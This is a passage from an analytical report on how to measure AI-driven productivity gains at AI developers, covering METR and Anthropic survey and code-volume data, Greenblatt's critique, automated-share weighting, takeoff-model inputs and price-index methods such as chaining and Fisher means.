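Kwa gives three plausible reasons the true uplift could be below 2. One is that agents may write more lines than people do for the same result. An early 2025 METR trial randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Ten developers completed tasks under both conditions, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per pull request with AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Adjusting for it reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift in his second model to between 1.8 and 2.1.

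Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise in code per person, from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and in his experience the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones. This is a reasonable argument about the recent growth, but the earlier 2.5 figure may already include some padding. Kwa also recognizes that code could get even longer if researchers no longer have time to read it.

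Researchers may also write a lot of code that is barely useful. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for monitoring agents, and a complete new statistical analysis for a single sanity check. His model allows for some of this, because each extra line adds less value than the one before, but the uplift would be lower if researchers wrote more such code than the model predicts. If half of the merged lines were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the amount of useful code would have risen 4.4-fold, and the first model would give an uplift of 2.1.

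Kwa suggests a lower limit on the value of such code. He and most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speed-up on it. If someone sensibly spends an hour with an agent on work that would take 25 hours by hand, the result must be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of its human-equivalent hours. This limit is weak, since human-equivalent hours could still overstate the code's value by up to a factor of 25.

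Third, coding with agents is fun, so people may do more of it than helps their research. They may also misjudge how much it helps. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

Other changes would raise the estimate. If AI made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

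Kwa states that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's first model, that would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so the average could change because people had started or stopped coding.

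The disagreement is mostly about facts Anthropic could check. It could have people classify a random sample of merged code by purpose and value and measure how much shorter each piece could be without losing anything. A record of how much time its researchers now spend coding would show whether ε is above or below 1.

### Asking people about speed and value

Workers can also estimate the gain in value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, defined as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without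 AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median answer on speed was 3 times. The medians on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

The sample was not representative. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People who had thought a lot about AI, or had unusual views on it, may have been more likely to finish. About 70% of respondents received payment, averaging $200. METR removed 10 respondents whose answers were inconsistent or impossible, and the median for speed is somewhat sensitive to the criteria for removal.

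METR had predicted that speed would exceed value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. The survey results fit that prediction, but they also fit several other explanations. Respondents may have found value harder to judge than time. More output may bring diminishing returns even when people keep doing the same kinds of tasks. Wording also had a large effect. METR designed two of the value questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. The highest median for value is 1.4 times the lowest, which is nearly as large as the 1.5-fold gap between speed (3) and value (2).

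A gap of this size can arise without Cadillac tasks. In METR's example of pull requests that become five times as fast, the engineer keeps making the same two products, and the uplift is 3 on new tasks and 2.2 in value. METR was surprised that the gap in the survey wasn't larger, because it had expected cases like an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone would give a speed gain of 3.9 for the whole week (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), with little added value.

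Both medians may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Knowing about the trial in which developers misjudged their speed may have made them more accurate or too cautious, and their work may also differ from other people's. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit.

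### Applying the formula to METR's transcripts

METR estimated speed-ups from its staff's Claude Code transcripts rather than from people's overall impressions. It measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, and used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of those that staff made for 34 of the sessions. They exclude failed attempts and the time spent setting up agents.

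The speed-ups apply only to time spent with Claude Code, but METR also reports how many hours that was on a typical active day, so Cunningham's formula can be used with time shares from after AI adoption. The last three columns below assume an eight-hour day with no help from AI outside those hours.

| Staff member | Hours a day with Claude Code | Speed-up in those hours | Whole-day uplift on new tasks | Uplift in value at ε = 1 | Uplift in value at ε = 2 |
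|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.05 | 6.3× | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| E | 2.99 | 3.3× | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| G | 1.26 | 2.1× | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

For the heaviest of these three users, the estimated gain ranges from 70% to 150%, depending on the choice of ε. The estimates are probably too high for all three, partly because specialists are faster at their own work than a generic engineer. When METR asked several staff members how much Claude Code had sped them up on particular days, they all gave figures below METR's estimates.

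The highest speed-up in any one session was 196 times. A staff member used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The language model estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, but without an agent, a person might have tried only three or four of the tools and picked one. Epoch AI similarly warns that its estimates of the engineering effort in OpenAI's Codex repository are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

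### Greenblatt on Anthropic's fourfold claim

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive. The company took the figure seriously but concluded that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, since research also needs compute. It added that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. Anthropic also reported that when it followed up on early claims of major research contributions by the model, it found each contribution was real but smaller or different than people had first thought.

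Ryan Greenblatt objects in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that "productivity" could mean several things. One is how much slower the company would have been at last week's work without AI, which is the uplift on new tasks. Another is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be just as well off, which Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration. This second measure is close to the uplift in value and to what Kwa estimates. Greenblatt distinguishes both from the fraction of work that AI does, and notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than everyone working ten times as fast.

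His own low-confidence guess for serial labor acceleration at Anthropic in April was 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He would have radically shortened his forecasts for AI progress if he had believed the figure was 4.

He also disputes how much acceleration a doubling of progress would require. He assumes that research speeds up in proportion to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

and that research drives about two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs driving the rest. If labor becomes four times as fast and compute doesn't change, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress 1.75 times as fast. A doubling of AI progress takes an acceleration of about 5.3, whereas Anthropic's statement implies about 40. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. If the exponent on labor were 0.3 or 0.7, which he considers somewhat plausible, a fourfold acceleration would speed up AI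 progress by 1.3 or 2.1 times.

Greenblatt's 1.55 and Kwa's 2.5 are estimates of nearly the same quantity. Part of the difference could be timing, since Greenblatt wrote in April and Kwa's code data seem to run to about mid-May. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research and development labor. Most of the remaining difference between Greenblatt's and Kwa's figures depends on how much of the new code is worth having, since Rush's adjustments alone would lower Kwa's figure to about 1.6.

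Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids the need to value the code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

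In Greenblatt's formula, 80% of a doubling would require a labor acceleration of about 4.2, and 80% of the lower figure would require about 2.0. Kwa's 2.5 is between the two. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 is lower than both, but he made it six months earlier, when Anthropic's models were weaker.

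## How the automated share depends on the weights

A developer that can't say how much faster AI makes its staff may find it easier to report the share of its work that AI does. That share also depends on which tasks count as work and how each is weighted. In the earlier example, a team had 1,000 hours of past tickets, and agents could complete tickets that made up 56% of those hours. Suppose the same mix of tickets comes in again, and the team also has agents do 530 human-equivalent hours of added work. Most of the added work is tests and tools, because cheap labor cuts their cost the most.

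| Category | Old work (hours) | Added work (hours) | New total | Agents complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features and infrastructure | 500 | 0 | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Debugging | 250 | 0 | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Tests and tools | 100 | 450 | 550 | 540 (98%) |
| Ablations | 150 | 80 | 230 | 200 (87%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 | 1,530 | 1,090 (71%) |

The automated share rises from 56% to 71%, even though agents still can't do any of the old tickets that they couldn't do before. About 11 of the 15 points come from the change in the categories' weights. The other 4 come from higher completion rates for ablations and for tests and tools, because agents did all of the added work in those categories. A developer that updated the weights but kept the old completion rates would get 67%.

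The rise is smaller when measured by value. If an hour of added work is worth a fifth of an hour of old work, the 530 added hours count as 106, and the automated share is 666 out of 1,106, or 60%. The one-fifth is invented, but its plausible range is limited. Suppose each hour of automated work needs a tenth of an hour of review. A sensible team wouldn't add work worth less than its review time, and it would probably have already done by hand anything worth more than a full hour. Within those limits, the share by value is between 58% and 71%.

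There is little evidence on where in that range the value of real added work falls. In a discussion of Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, one commenter writes that their team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. That would put the extra tests near the bottom of the range, at least for that team.

People now spend 440 hours on the old work that agents can't do and 109 hours reviewing agents' output, so human time falls 45%, from 1,000 hours to 549. A fifth of the remaining time goes to this review, which the old tickets didn't include.

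Without the added work, people would have spent 496 hours to produce 1,000 hours' worth of results. With it, they spend 549 hours to produce 1,106 hours' worth. The automated share went up by 15 points, but the team still gets about 2.0 hours' worth of results from each hour of human time.

### Why the share can approach 100%

Let H be the hours of old work, A_old the fraction of them that agents complete, and R the human-equivalent hours of added work that agents complete. Agents then do A_old × H + R hours out of a total of H + R, so

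A_new = (A_old × H + R) / (H + R)

The part left to people is easier to follow:

1 − A_new = (1 − A_old) × H / (H + R)

People's 440 hours of old work stay the same, but the total they are divided by grows as the team has agents do more added work. The table shows how this changes the automated share.

| Added work (hours) | Automated share | Human time, including review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 496 |
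| 530 | 71% | 549 |
| 1,200 | 80% | 616 |
| 3,400 | 90% | 836 |
| 5,040 | 93% | 1,000 |

In the last row, review takes up all the time that agents saved. A team with 1,000 hours of human time therefore can't raise the automated share above 93% unless review takes less time or agents can do more of the old work. If an hour of automated work needed only a hundredth of an hour of review, the limit would be 99%.

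The formula assumes that agents do all of the completed added work. This is roughly right because when an agent fails at a task that wasn't worth an engineer's time, the task usually stays undone. If the team asks for 600 hours of added work and agents fail at tasks that make up 70 of those hours, their success rate is 88%, but the record of finished work contains 530 hours of added work, all done by agents.

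A suite built from those finished tickets would also be truncated, because it would leave out added work that was too hard for the agents of the time. Those agents would score close to 100% on the added work in the suite, so their score would be little evidence of how much more added work the team wanted. The suite would still include some added work that agents couldn't finish alone. For example, an engineer may spend an hour finishing a tool that an agent left nine-tenths done, even if the whole tool wasn't worth ten hours of the engineer's time.

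### Work that people and agents share

That half-finished tool is one example of work that people and agents do together. A researcher may design an ablation, have an agent write the code, correct it twice and interpret the results. Crediting the agent with all or none of this work misstates the automated share.

Anthropic's research on how AI affects the labor market gives full weight to tasks that people hand over to AI entirely and half weight to tasks they do with AI's help. It then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time people spend on them. In the example, if people shared half of the added work with agents, this rule would reduce the automated share from 71% to 63%. If they shared all of it, the share would be 54%. Added work raises the share only if agents get credit for a larger fraction of it than the 56% they get for the original work, and in this last case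 they get credit for only 50%.

Giving the agent half the credit for a shared task is convenient but can be far from the real division of labor. The engineer who supervised Claude's 800 API fixes, for example, surely didn't do half of that four-year job. A better rule would credit the agent with the fraction of hours it saves. If a shared task takes ten hours by hand and three with an agent, the agent gets 70% of the credit.

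Most respondents to Anthropic's 2025 survey could fully delegate little of their work, but sharing tasks with AI instead of fully delegating them is probably less common now. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude Code succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which sessions were successful, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move these rates in the short term. If staff started bringing Claude easier open-ended problems, the rate would rise for the same reason the team's automated share rose in the example.

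### When human work grows

The example leaves out how people use the time they save. The work used to take them 1,000 hours and now takes 549, so a company that keeps the same staff has 451 hours to fill.

If people spend the 451 spare hours on more of the new mix of work, with agents doing the same part as before, everything grows by the same factor and the automated share doesn't change. That share is 1,090 of 1,639 hours, or 67%, counting the review of agents' output as separate work. If people instead spend all 451 hours on new work that agents can't do, such as choosing research directions or investigating surprising results, the total rises to 2,090 hours and the automated share falls to 52%. The automated share by value would be 43% if an hour of this new human work is worth as much as an hour of old work and review has no value of its own.

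Historical weights would then overstate the automated share instead of understating it. With N for the hours of new work that people do, including review, the formula becomes

A_new = (A_old × H + R) / (H + R + N)

This is higher than A_old only if R / (R + N) is higher than A_old. Historical weights therefore understate the future share if agents do a larger part of the new work than they did of the old, and overstate it if they do a smaller part. In the example, the historical and future shares are equal at 416 hours of new human work. Review takes up 109 of those hours, so the team could add another 307 hours of human work before the historical 56% overstated the future share.

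Old work can also shrink. For categories with fixed completion rates a_j, and shares of all hours that change from w_j to w′_j,

A_new − A_old = Σ (w′_j − w_j) × a_j

The automated share rises if the categories where agents do best grow or the others shrink. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, gives an example of a task that could disappear. People write memos to summarize their results for colleagues, but AI systems may have other ways to communicate with each other. If 50 of the 440 hours of work that agents couldn't do were spent on memos that nobody needs anymore, removing those hours would raise the automated share from 71% to 74%. If agents had been writing those memos, the share would fall to 70%.

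Nobody has published enough data to show which direction is more common at AI developers. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that in almost every kind of task, staff spent somewhat less time and produced considerably more. The company couldn't tell whether staff put the saved time into more engineering, other work, reviewing Claude's output or activities outside work. Some respondents reported spending much more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at where the company's researchers spend their time. Records of this kind could show which direction is more common if they go back far enough.

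Anthropic expects people's role to narrow toward reviewing work and choosing what to work on. One of its tests suggests that people will keep making at least some of those choices for now. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is weak evidence of how often models choose better overall, because Anthropic selected the moments according to how well people had done. But the results suggest that a company that let a model make every such decision would lose many good choices.

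The automated share can be high even when human work increases. Anthropic describes a possible future in which people spend most of their time setting directions, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude does the rest. Measured in human-equivalent hours, AI would do more than 90% of the work even though the company's staff were as busy as ever. Historical weights would overstate that share only if agents could do an even larger part of the historical mix of work.

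### More than 80% of the code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

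Claude's share of merged code can be above 80% even if Claude has replaced none of the coding that people used to do. Merged code per engineer has grown eightfold. If people still wrote every line they used to write and Claude wrote only the extra lines, Claude's share would be seven-eighths, or 87.5%.

That isn't what happened, since one employee told the company that they hadn't written any code for about five months. But the two figures can't show how much of the old work Claude took over. If all the growth is added work and Claude wrote all of it, a true share of 90% would mean that Claude does 20% of the old coding, and 95% would mean 60%. A true share of exactly 80% would be impossible under these assumptions, because the lines from other sources would be 1.6 times the old output. If the reported share is 80%, then either the tracking misses a lot of Claude's code, other software generates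 a lot of code, or people write some of the added code too. The assumption that all the growth is added work is also doubtful, since engineers may be building more features of the kinds they always built.

Lines of code are also a poor unit for measuring the automated share. If Claude needs 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same result (Kwa's rough figure for padding), its 80% of the lines produces about 69% of the results. Coding is only part of researchers' work, too. If it used to take half their time, as Kwa assumed, an AI that did 80% of the coding and nothing else would do 40% of the old mix of work.

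In the 2025 survey, added work made up about 16% of everything staff did. That figure allows a rough estimate of how far such work could move the automated share. In the invented example, agents could do 56% of a company's old mix of work. If they also did all of the added work, the share on the new mix would be 0.84 × 56% + 16%, or 63%. If people shared all the added work with agents and the agents got half credit for it, the share would be 55%.

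Using historical weights may have put the automated share off by only a few percentage points in either direction in 2025. That conclusion is uncertain because the survey's unit of work is ambiguous, and the error has probably grown as models have improved.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic has since published a broader figure, saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of AI R&D is done by AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic divided its model R&D into 378 categories of tasks, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, not the task list or the individual ratings.

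This measure covers research as well as code, so it reflects the whole job better than the 80% figure does. "Leads" is also a stricter standard than "helps with". On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, AI leads a task at level 4, where it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic may define "leads" differently.

Staff time is hard to use as a weight because staff spend less time on work once AI takes it over. In the example, agents count as leading a category if they complete at least 80% of it. They lead in tests and tools and in ablations, both before and after the added work.

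| Weight | Total hours | Hours in the two categories that agents lead | Share that agents lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past engineer hours | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| Human-equivalent hours, new mix | 1,530 | 780 | 51% |
| Current staff time | 549 | 114 | 21% |

All three shares describe the same agents and the same team. When the weights are current staff time, the automated share falls from 25% to 21% as the team starts using agents, because people now need only 114 hours for the two categories that agents lead.

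If Anthropic used current staff time, its 26% could therefore correspond to a much larger share of human-equivalent hours. In later reports, the figure could also rise more slowly than actual automation, or even fall. If Anthropic instead used the time staff spent on each category before they had agents, the figure is closer to a score with historical weights and leaves out added work.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog goes further and calls the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless, because it doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. That is fair criticism of a share published without its unit or mix of work, but too strong as a general rule. Someone estimating how much AI output a company's reviewers have to check needs the 71% in the example, since even a low-value dashboard can contain a security flaw. The 56% is the right figure for judging whether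 agents could replace the engineers on last year's projects.

### What forecasting models need

Models of AI progress use the automated share to predict how fast AI could speed up its own development, so the share has to match each model's definition of research. Tadepalli studies the conditions for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. The model calculates total research output from a fixed list of tasks, each weighted by the labor it requires, so a task that takes a skilled person ten hours counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. The model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, called its time horizon, and none that are longer. The automated share α is the fraction of all task-hours in tasks within that horizon.

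Tasks in this model can't easily replace one another. The elasticity of substitution σ between them is 0.61 in the main calibration, so the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else. Even with unlimited AI labor, research output can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the researchers would produce without AI. This ceiling is very sensitive to α. With the 56% from the old mix, it is about 8 times L. With the 60% by value it is about 11 times, and with the 71% by human-equivalent hours it is about 24 times. A forecaster who used 71% instead of 56% would triple the ceiling because the team had asked for more tests.

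The old mix fits this model better. When σ is below 1, research output is zero if any task on the model's list goes undone. Research made progress before people had agents, when nobody did the added work, so added work can't be on that list. New human work could be on it if research with agents can't proceed without that work. Review is the clearest example, and leaving it out would make α too high.

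Tadepalli's result depends more on how fast the automated share grows than on its level. For an explosion, the share of work that only people can do has to shrink by more than about 29% a year. Separately, AI has to become cheaper to run quickly enough. Suppose a developer measures its automated share on each year's actual mix of work. If added work alone makes the total grow by 40% a year, the human share shrinks by 29% a year even if agents don't improve. The developer's data would then appear to put it right at the threshold for capability.

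Tadepalli avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks from METR instead of a developer's records. METR timed skilled people on 96 tasks, and Tadepalli uses those times to estimate how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, with a range of 30% to 73%. A one-time addition of many short tasks that AI can already do would raise the automated share but wouldn't change these percentages, which depend on how work is distributed among the long tasks.

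This makes the weights consistent over time but not necessarily accurate, because METR chose its tasks to test AI models, not to represent how developers spend their hours. Any error may not matter much for the paper's main conclusion. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about long tasks accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in that result, compared with 45% for how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run.

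Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is one source for the range of elasticities that Tadepalli cites. A takeoff model estimates how long AI takes to go from doing a modest share of tasks to doing nearly all of them. Both shares need to be based on the same list of tasks, with weights from one base year. Otherwise a company could get part of the way from the first share to the second by having agents write dashboards. But a fixed list can become outdated. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out the work that mattered.

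According to Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project's timelines model can be expressed in terms of serial labor acceleration. That measure should use the new mix of work, weighted by value, because the new mix is what people actually do with AI. In the example, the new mix contains 1,530 human-equivalent hours of work and people spend 549 hours on it, which gives an acceleration of 2.8. Weighting the added work by value lowers this to 2.0.

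## Building weights that allow for a changing mix

An evaluator can't observe next year's work mix, but can find out how much a score depends on the mix. The simplest way is to test one model on two samples of work. One comes from tickets finished before agents were available, and the other from everything the team finished in the latest quarter, including work that agents did alone. Both samples are weighted by human-equivalent hours, so someone has to estimate how long each item in the newer sample would have taken by hand. In the earlier example, the two scores are 56% and 71%. If the samples were tested on different models, the gap would also include the improvement from one model to the next.

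Reporting both scores shows readers how much the mix matters. The newer score is less reliable because it depends on estimates of hours that nobody worked.

### The geometric mean of the two measures

Anyone who wants a single figure can borrow one from price statistics. The economist Irving Fisher recommended multiplying the Laspeyres and Paasche indices and taking the square root. For uplift, the equivalent is

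U_Fisher = √(U_old × U_new)

In the two worked examples from METR (2026), the geometric mean is exactly the gain in value. When AI makes pull requests twice as fast, the gain is √(1.33 × 1.5) ≈ 1.41. When it makes them five times as fast, the gain is √(1.67 × 3) ≈ 2.24.

The match is exact because METR defined value as √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer splits the day equally between the two. If AI makes half of the day's work β times as fast, U_old is 2β/(1 + β) and U_new is (1 + β)/2. Their product is β, so their geometric mean is √β, which is also the gain in value.

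The match does not hold when the split is unequal. The table shows results for several elasticities of substitution (ε), using Cunningham's example of tasks that took 10% of someone's time before AI made them five times as fast.

| ε | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift on new tasks | Geometric mean | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
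| 1 | 8.7% | 40.0% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 142.9% | 62.5% | 40.0% |

The geometric mean is too high in every row but the first. It would be nearly exact if the tasks had become only 1.1 times as fast, so it works best when the two measures are close together.

Added work makes the geometric mean much less accurate. The engineer with ten dashboards had an uplift of zero on old tasks and about 20% on new tasks. The geometric mean is 9%, but the real gain was 0.5%. If each dashboard would have taken 400 hours by hand, the geometric mean would be 73% and the real gain would still be 0.5%. In the example with 1,000 hours of tickets, uplift is 2.0 on the old mix and 2.8 on the new one, so the geometric mean is 2.4. But if an hour of added work is worth a fifth of an hour of old work, the team's output per hour only doubled.

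### Updating the weights and chaining the results

Price statisticians also deal with changing habits by chaining. They replace the basket often, compare each period with the one before rather than with a distant base year, and multiply the results.

For each link in the chain, an AI developer needs to know how staff divided their time last quarter and how much faster each kind of task has become since then. If pull requests become five times as fast, as in METR's second example, a single comparison puts the gain in value between 1.67 and 3 times. If the speed-up comes in four equal steps and the developer measures the mix of work at each one, the chained bounds are 2.06 and 2.42, and the true gain is 2.24. In Cunningham and Whitfill's terms, chaining replaces one wide rectangle with several narrow ones that follow the demand curve more closely.

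Chaining also makes ordinary timesheets useful. Each link compares this quarter's agents only with last quarter's, not with a world without AI, so last quarter's actual hours are the right weights. For tasks that take almost no human time, the weights need to be in dollars and include the cost of inference.

Chaining also helps with Cadillac tasks if the time they take falls gradually. Suppose the time to build a dashboard drops from 40 hours to 10, then to 4 and finally to 1, and the engineer starts building them only at the last step. The first two links show no gain. The last compares ten dashboards at one hour each with ten at four hours each, so the chained uplift on new tasks is 1.5%, far closer to the true 0.5% than the original 20% was. A developer can measure the four hours by giving the task to last quarter's model, whereas a statistician can't check last year's price for a product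 that wasn't on sale then. But if the time falls from 40 hours to 1 in a single release, chaining doesn't help.

A chained index can also drift. When prices fall during a sale and then return to normal, the index may not return to where it started, because people bought unusual amounts in between. Drift should be a smaller problem for a developer than for a supermarket, because the time agents need mostly falls. But a quarter spent clearing old tickets could still distort the weights for the next link.

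### What consumer price indices still miss

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has updated the weights in its main consumer price index every year since 2023, after two decades of updates every two years. The new weights come from spending about two years earlier. The bureau also publishes a chained index that uses spending from both months it compares, but it must revise that index later because spending data take time to arrive. A two-year lag would be far too long for AI developers, but they can collect their own data much faster.

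Frequent updates solve only part of the problem. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a group of economists that reviewed the index for the US Senate, estimated that it overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. The commission attributed 0.4 points to people switching between goods and 0.1 to people switching to cheaper stores. The remaining 0.6 came from new products and better quality, which new weights alone don't fix. When mobile phones enter the basket, the index starts tracking their price but leaves out the gain from being able to buy one.

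The standard solution, from the economist John Hicks, is to treat a new product as if it had been on sale before, at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. Jerry Hausman applied this to a new cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. He used sales data to estimate how demand would fall as the price rose, and concluded that the price index for cereal might be about 25% too high because it ignored new brands. His result depends on how people would behave at prices no store had charged.

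Added work is harder to value than cereal because it has no market price. If a box of cereal costs $4, everyone who buys one presumably values it at $4 or more, and some other shoppers decided it wasn't worth that much. Nobody buys an internal dashboard, and the hours it would take to build by hand can't substitute for a price because nobody was willing to spend them.

Hicks's idea still suggests a better weight. Let h_i be the hours that task i would take by hand, and r_i the most hours of other work that the team would give up to have it done. The weight is then

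w_i = the smaller of h_i and r_i

An old ticket usually keeps its full weight, because someone chose to spend those hours on it. A dashboard that would take 40 hours by hand but is worth only two hours of work gets a weight of two. With these weights, the uplift on the engineer's new mix is 2,010/2,000, or 0.5%, which is the true gain. To use the rule, a developer has to find r_i, which tickets don't record.

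### Sampling dropped tickets and reduced scope

One way to estimate r_i is to ask engineers about work they turned down. The evaluator lists the tickets the team dropped during the period the old suite covers, removes duplicates and requests that nobody wants, and draws a random sample. A backlog from a longer period would exaggerate the work added in a normal year. Screening matters because, in the open-source studies, perhaps a tenth of the dropped tickets looked like work that cheap agents could bring back.

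Engineers then estimate how many hours each ticket would take by hand and how many hours of their own work they would give up to have it done. They should make both estimates before any agent attempts the task, because seeing a finished tool can make them overrate the request and seeing a failed attempt can make them underrate it. Having two engineers rate each ticket separately would show how far their judgments differ.

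After that, agents attempt every ticket whose rated value exceeds the cost of review, inference and any experiments.

Suppose 600 dropped tickets remain after screening and the evaluator samples 60. Engineers rate 15 of them as worth doing at agent cost, and agents complete 12. On average, each of those 12 would take six hours by hand, but engineers would give up only an hour and a half of their time to get it done. Each sampled ticket represents ten, so the completed added work totals 720 human-equivalent hours, or 180 capped hours. Including the 1,000 hours of old tickets gives an automated share of 74% with human-equivalent hours and 63% with capped hours.

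With a sample of only 60, finding 12 successes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 32%. The first figure could therefore be between 69% and 79%, and the second, capped figure between 60% and 66%. The capped figure varies less because each added task carries less weight.

The sample also includes the three worthwhile tickets on which agents failed, which a suite built from finished work would probably leave out.

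Dropped tickets don't show what engineers cut from the tickets they finished. A company could record those cuts by adding a field to its ticket form that asks what the engineer left out for lack of time, such as extra tests or random seeds. Neither source covers ideas that people never wrote down because they seemed to take far too much labor, so the method probably underestimates added work.

### Making agents slightly more expensive

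People's choices may be more reliable than their ratings. Adding a small obstacle, such as the CAPTCHAs Cunningham proposes, shows which tasks people would give up.

To turn this into weights, a company could randomly add different amounts of work to agent requests and record how many people abandon their requests at each level. In the dashboard example, an agent-built dashboard takes one hour of the engineer's time. If the engineer still goes ahead with 30 minutes added but gives up with 90 minutes added, r_i is between 1.5 and 2.5 hours.

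The added burden has to take up people's attention. In METR's developer experiment, people often worked on something else while waiting for an agent, so a slower agent may burden them very little. CAPTCHAs would hold their attention but annoy highly paid researchers, who might respond by combining several requests into one or using another tool. People may also resubmit an abandoned request a week later, so the company would need to keep tracking it. And to learn that a test suite is worth three days of work, the company would have to make someone spend nearly three days to get it.

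### What to ask in a survey

Surveys take fewer resources than experiments, and companies already rely on them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February 2026 judgment of Claude Opus 4.6's R&D abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

Small changes in a survey question's wording can affect which mix of work people have in mind. In its 2025 survey, Anthropic asked how much more people got done in the same time, which could refer to tasks, hours or value. In March 2026, it more specifically asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic describes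 the method in section 2.3.5 of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card.

The new wording should exclude a dashboard project that exists only because of AI, but it doesn't clearly exclude a dashboard that someone built as part of an old project, or the thirty tests that replaced three. A respondent could count that dashboard and the tests as extra output on a project they would have done anyway.

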